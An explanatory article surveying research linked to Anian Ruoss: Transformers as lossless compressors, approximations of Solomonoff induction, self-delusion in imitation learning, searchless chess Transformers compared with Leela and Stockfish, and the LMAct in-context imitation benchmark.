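The small Transformer in the table beat LZMA2 on text even with its size counted, but it was useless on images and audio. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues asked whether better training data would fix this. They trained models on 165 GB of raw, untokenized bytes of text, images or audio, or an even mixture of two or all three. The largest models had about 20 million parameters and took up 40 MB, so counting their size adds only 0.04 to the compression ratio for a 1 GB file.

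The test files came from other sources than the training data. For instance, the models learned text from Wikipedia, books and patents and then had to compress Reddit posts. These are the best ratios, with the size of the model included where the receiver needs it:

| Data | Small Transformers | Bellard's online Transformer (2021) | Best standard compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 0.487 | 0.509 | 0.538 (FLAC) |
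| Images | 0.285 | 0.281 | 0.260 (JPEG-XL) |
| Text | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.286 (LZMA2) |

The audio samples kept both of their bytes this time, so FLAC's figure isn't comparable with the earlier one. The paper lists JPEG-XL among the compressors its models beat, but in its results JPEG-XL does better on images. The best model for each kind of data was also chosen by its score on the test file, which inflates the models' results somewhat. The models would probably still lead on audio and text, where the gaps are large.

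A model trained on all three kinds of data compressed each nearly as well as a model trained on that kind alone. But no model beat the standard compressors on a kind of data it had not been trained on. The paper attributes this to small Transformers learning the typical statistical patterns of each kind of data and carrying little over from one to another. Consistent with this, models trained on 33 GB of text alone compressed text better than models trained on 82.5 GB of text plus 82.5 GB of images or audio.

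Chinchilla did transfer some of what it learned, and Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues see a qualitative difference between small and very large models. Size may well be the reason, but Chinchilla also differed in its training text and used a tokenizer, and neither study varied size alone across the whole range.

Transformers are still impractical for compressing everyday files. The best text model needed more than five days to compress 1 GB, while gzip needed 102 seconds. Decompression is even slower, because the model needs all the earlier symbols before it can predict the next one. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, made arithmetic coding with language models up to 5.8 times faster for encoding and 3.0 times faster for decoding. They conclude that better engineering cannot remove the need for one model call per decoded token.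 A compressor can make fewer calls only if it produces a longer code.

### A mixture of all programs

The adjusted rate charges a predictor for its own length. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff used a similar idea to define an ideal predictor. Take a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and consider every program it could run. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

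M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability that symbol b comes after the string x is M(xb) divided by M(x). Suppose x is 01010101. A short program that repeats 01 forever matches x. A program that prints these eight digits and then a 1 also matches, but it needs extra instructions and so has less weight. The mixture therefore gives 0 a higher probability than 1.

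This method is called Solomonoff induction. For any predictor q that a computer can run, the code length under the mixture is at most the code length under q plus the length of q's program. The adjusted rate measures that sum. On a long enough file, the program's length becomes negligible, so no computable predictor does noticeably better than the mixture. No computer can calculate the mixture exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever.

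In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and nine co-authors, including Ruoss, tried to train networks to approximate it. They used meta-learning, which means training a model on many tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. Each task was a random program in a tiny language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict its output, which was up to 256 symbols long. A network that minimizes log-loss on data from many sources should end up predicting like a weighted mixture of those sources. Laplace's rule for coin flips is a simple case, where the mixture covers all possible biases.

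Larger networks predicted the programs' output better. When networks trained only on this output were tested on other data, Transformers did best on the 15 tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy study, and LSTMs did best on sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The Transformers' accuracy was only slightly better than uniform guessing, which is weak evidence of transfer. In separate tests, Transformers trained directly on those two kinds of data failed on sequences four times as long as those in training.

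In theory, training converges to Solomonoff induction only in the limit. This assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the mixture, and a training method that finds the right parameters. The caps on program length, running time and output must also grow without bound. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff induction is.

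Ruoss also worked on simpler mixtures, where the best possible predictor is known. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used sources that change without warning, as if someone swapped the coin partway through. Trained networks came close to the best predictors, which must infer both when the last swap happened and how the current coin behaves. The 2025 paper on prompt tuning treats a prompt as evidence that shifts the weights in the mixture, which limits what prompting can do. A run of heads can make a network trained on coins of every bias expect a mostly-heads coin, but no run of flips can make it expect either a mostly-heads or a mostly-tails coin with equal probability, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. Producing that expectation requires changing the network's parameters.

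Real networks only approximate these mixtures, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) identified the effect of imperfect training as an open problem. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) partly answered it. It proved that if a network's log-loss is η bits above the ideal, averaged over all sources by weight, then its extra prediction error, averaged the same way, is also at most about η. For a single source of weight w, however, the extra error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. If η is 0.01 and the source's weight is one in a million, the extra error can be around 10,000, while the ideal predictor's total error on the same source is around 20.

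Their proof shows this with a predictor that matches the ideal except after one rare opening, where it guesses at random for a long time. Because the opening is rare, the average loss hardly changes, but the predictor fails every time on a source that always starts that way. A low average log-loss is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts rare kinds of data well. Li and Teng propose giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data, since the guarantee for a group of tasks depends on that share.

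## Can a model trained to predict also act and plan?

A model that predicts an expert's next move can play by making the moves it predicts. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed that this can fail even when the predictions are perfect. Ruoss did not co-write the paper, but seven of its 19 authors wrote the 2022 Chomsky-hierarchy study with him, and he refers to the problem in his later work on learning from demonstrations.

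### Mistaking a guess for evidence

In the paper's example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The model predicts well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses. After the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with probability 1, which is correct because the expert never errs.

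Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks each box with probability 1/2, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it picks box 1. If it goes on predicting as it did before, it updates on its own pick as if the expert had made it:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, and it would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. The error of treating one's own action as evidence about the world is called self-delusion.

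The 1 and the 0 in the calculation describe the expert, who opens box 1 only if the prize is there. The model's pick has nothing to do with where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as an intervention, an event set from outside, written do(·). The pick is then equally likely wherever the prize is, so it drops out:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, because that does depend on where the prize is.

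The error can compound over several rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines, who chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. Suppose a model imitating the expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That result is three times as likely if another machine is best, so the odds that machine 3 is best should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence doubles those odds after losing. In two of three runs, such a model settled on a wrong machine, and in one of those it played that machine in 19 of 20 rounds. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it found the best machine in all three runs.

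The proposed remedy, which Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, changes the training. The model predicts the expert's action, then makes its own choice, and the game continues from that choice. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what the right action would have been, and the model's log-loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. For observations, such as the contents of a box, the model gets the ordinary log-loss. The model's own choices carry no information about the hidden facts during this training, so it learns not to treat them as evidence.

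This requires an expert to be available throughout training, and recordings can't replace the expert. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording that starts with box 2 comes from a game with the prize in box 2, so it shows the wrong result for this game. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, and the paper leaves the problem open. The problem affects language models because people write for reasons that their text often doesn't reveal, and because a chatbot's input includes its own earlier sentences as well as the user's.

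However, treating actions as evidence does no harm if no hidden factor influences both the expert's actions and the outcomes. It does little harm when the observations largely reveal the hidden factor. Chess is close to this case, since both players see the whole board.

### Chess without search at playing time

Strong chess programs search through moves, replies and further replies, often over millions of positions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (February 2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues asked whether a Transformer could learn to play well without doing this. They retitled the paper *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers: A Case Study on Chess* for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Amortized planning means training a network to output good moves directly, so that no search runs when it plays.

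The training data came from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site, mostly between humans of widely varying strength. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labeled moves. The evaluations would have taken about 8,680 days if run one after another. The largest trained network takes about 0.06 seconds to choose a move.

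The network receives a position and one legal move. It divides its probability among 128 ranges of winning chance, and the weighted average is the move's score. If it gave 70% probability to a range around 60% and 30% to a range around 50%, the move would score 57%. It repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

So the network learns how good each move is, not just which move Stockfish would play. With the same number of training examples, a version trained only to copy Stockfish's choice was about 250 points weaker on Elo, the chess rating scale. A 200-point lead on that scale means an expected score of about 76%.

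Ruoss and his colleagues ran a tournament among chess programs, including AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. They also tested the programs on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where every move had to match the solution.

| Player | Search while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2007 | 85.5 |
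| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2224 | 92.1 |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 93.5 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1853 | 82.1 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2502 | 95.8 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Yes | 2706 | 99.1 |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the puzzle scores. Still, both programs that use search did better than the largest Transformer.

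The Transformer receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. Ruoss and his colleagues added a rule that scores such moves at 50%. The model may also fail to finish a game it is winning because it keeps switching between winning plans. In one game, the smallest model had a forced mate in three moves but started on a mate in five, because both fell into the top range of scores. When the model's five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers therefore checked them with Stockfish and, if its scores agreed, played Stockfish's choice among the five.

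### How much search is left?

With that workaround, the player on Lichess did use some search. It did so only in positions the network already rated as won, so the search helped it finish games more than gain the advantage.

A bigger qualification is that every label came from a Stockfish search, whose results the network learned to approximate. Ruoss and colleagues said so from the start and described their aim as finding out whether a network could approximate a search-based algorithm. "Without search" fairly describes how the network plays, but not how it got its skill. The later title makes this clearer. They also acknowledged that one variant, which rates the position after each legal move, could count as searching one move ahead, and they excluded it from the claim.

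A network may also do something like search inside its layers. The chess models improved with more layers, up to about eight, when the number of parameters was held fixed. That would fit a step-by-step calculation, but deeper networks often do better for other reasons. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found signs of learned planning in a Transformer from the Leela Chess Zero project.

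The "grandmaster-level" part of the title rests on a Lichess rating of 2895, from 174 blitz games (games with only a few minutes per player) against humans. Against bots, the same model was rated 2299. The two ratings are clearly not on the same scale. If they were, the model should score about 97% against itself. Stockfish, as used for the labels, was rated 2713 against bots, which is lower than the model's rating against humans, although Stockfish was about 400 points stronger in the direct tournament.

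Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost games, while many bots play on and give the model time to play without making progress. Humans and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two pools' ratings may have diverged. Bots may also punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do. The team did not test the model under official tournament conditions. Slower games would probably favor humans, since people play better with more time and this model doesn't. The evidence supports little more than grandmaster strength in online blitz against humans.

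### The comparison with Leela

The first version of the paper said that the model was, to the authors' knowledge, the strongest chess engine without explicit search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method, soon disputed this in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (21 February 2024). The project reported that its latest networks, also without search, were significantly stronger on puzzles rated 2200 to 2800. The comparison was only approximate because the project ran its own networks on 1,000 puzzles but took DeepMind's scores from a chart in the paper.

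Later tests used the same puzzle set and head-to-head games. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a 240-million-parameter network on Leela's games. It matched the DeepMind model's 93.5% on puzzles and was rated 2347 to the DeepMind model's 2299, with about a thirtieth of the computation. In the 2026 comparison by Monroe and colleagues, a newer Leela network reached 2374 with a single pass and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. The single pass took 7.6 billion operations, compared with 427 billion for each of the DeepMind model's moves. Most of that difference comes from the Leela network making one pass per move instead of the DeepMind model's 20 or so.

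Monroe and colleagues also credit Leela's positional encoding, which suits the geometry of the board. It does seem to help, since small networks using it rated 83 points higher in a test than those using an encoding that only marks each square's position. Monroe and colleagues' explanation of the DeepMind model's weakness is doubtful. They blame rotary encodings, which treat the board as a single line of squares and weaken the link between opposite corners, but Ruoss and colleagues report using learned encodings.

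Leela's networks also learned from search. They trained on games from an earlier network that searched 600 positions per move, and learned to predict the moves that search favored. Leela therefore undermines the claim to be strongest, but supports the broader finding that a network can learn much of what a search produces.

The final version of the chess paper added Leela to its comparisons, with and without search. It is also more cautious about scale. The first version said that all the scaling experiments pointed towards eventually closing the gap to Stockfish, though this was not certain. The final version says it is unclear whether more scale would close it. The later wording fits the results better, because all three model sizes fell well short of Stockfish.

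### Adding search back

Ruoss also worked on the opposite approach, combining a model with search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter Transformer on four board games written as text. Without search, its chess rating was 2923 on the paper's scale, about the same as the 270-million-parameter model's 2926. When a separate program used it to search, its rating rose to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. The model kept track of the board and the legal moves itself, so the search needed no chess engine. The Stockfish workaround was also no longer needed, because the model was trained to name the engine's preferred move.

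In a second method, the model wrote out a small search tree as text before choosing a move, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. Learning from search results and searching during play therefore work well together. However, the ratings don't account for time limits, and Schultz and colleagues warn that the searching versions would be too slow for real blitz games.

### Imitating an expert from the prompt

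These chess models all learned through training, but a general language model might learn to act from examples in its prompt. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six tasks with eight models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, three versions of Gemini, and OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o1. The paper appeared in December 2024 and at ICML, another major machine-learning conference, in 2025.

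Each prompt held between 0 and 512 complete demonstrations by an expert, up to a million tokens in all. It did not explain the task. The model then had to act in a new starting situation, one step at a time. These are the best results across all the settings tried:

| Task | Expert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a target on a grid | Shortest path | Most models largely solved it |
| Easy 7 × 7 crosswords | The solution | o1-preview and o1 solved nearly all |
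| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | Perfect play | The o1 models came close to the expert; the others struggled to beat random play |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | A trained agent | The best models reached about half the expert's score |
| Chess against the weakest Stockfish | Full-strength Stockfish | Models lost most games |
| Phoenix, an Atari shooting game | A trained agent | No model beat random actions |

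A much smaller network trained on 15 billion labeled moves plays chess far better than the language models in the earlier study. Those models could discuss chess in detail, but they often proposed illegal moves even when the prompt listed the legal ones. Their opponent was rated about 1300 and was weakened further by being allowed to examine only one position.

More demonstrations usually made little difference, but the Gemini models improved steadily on some versions of the grid task, and o1-mini and o1-preview reached expert level at tic-tac-toe with 256 demonstrations. On the cheetah task, one or two demonstrations helped most models, but adding more made them perform worse. The authors call this in-context interference and don't know its cause.

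As a check, the researchers gave each model one demonstration and started it in exactly the same situation, so that it only had to copy. All the models except o1-mini did well. They could evidently find and reproduce actions from their input, so their difficulty had another cause. But copying one demonstration is much easier than working out a general method from hundreds, and the test doesn't show whether the models struggled with long inputs or with learning the task.

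In Phoenix, the models tended to repeat the same action. Holding down the fire button releases only one shot, so they scored less than a player pressing buttons at random. Ruoss and colleagues do not attribute this to self-delusion, although it resembles the slot-machine player that kept choosing the same machine. They discuss self-delusion only as a problem for future tests in which the expert has hidden information, and they chose mostly tasks where everything relevant is visible. They also found that showing a model its own previous actions mostly improved its performance, whereas one would expect it to reduce performance if self-delusion were the main problem.

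The authors describe their scores as a lower bound, since other prompts might have worked better. The o1 models' results depended heavily on how much they could write while reasoning, which the authors capped at 8,192 tokens to limit cost. All eight models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do or how much they would gain from extra demonstrations.
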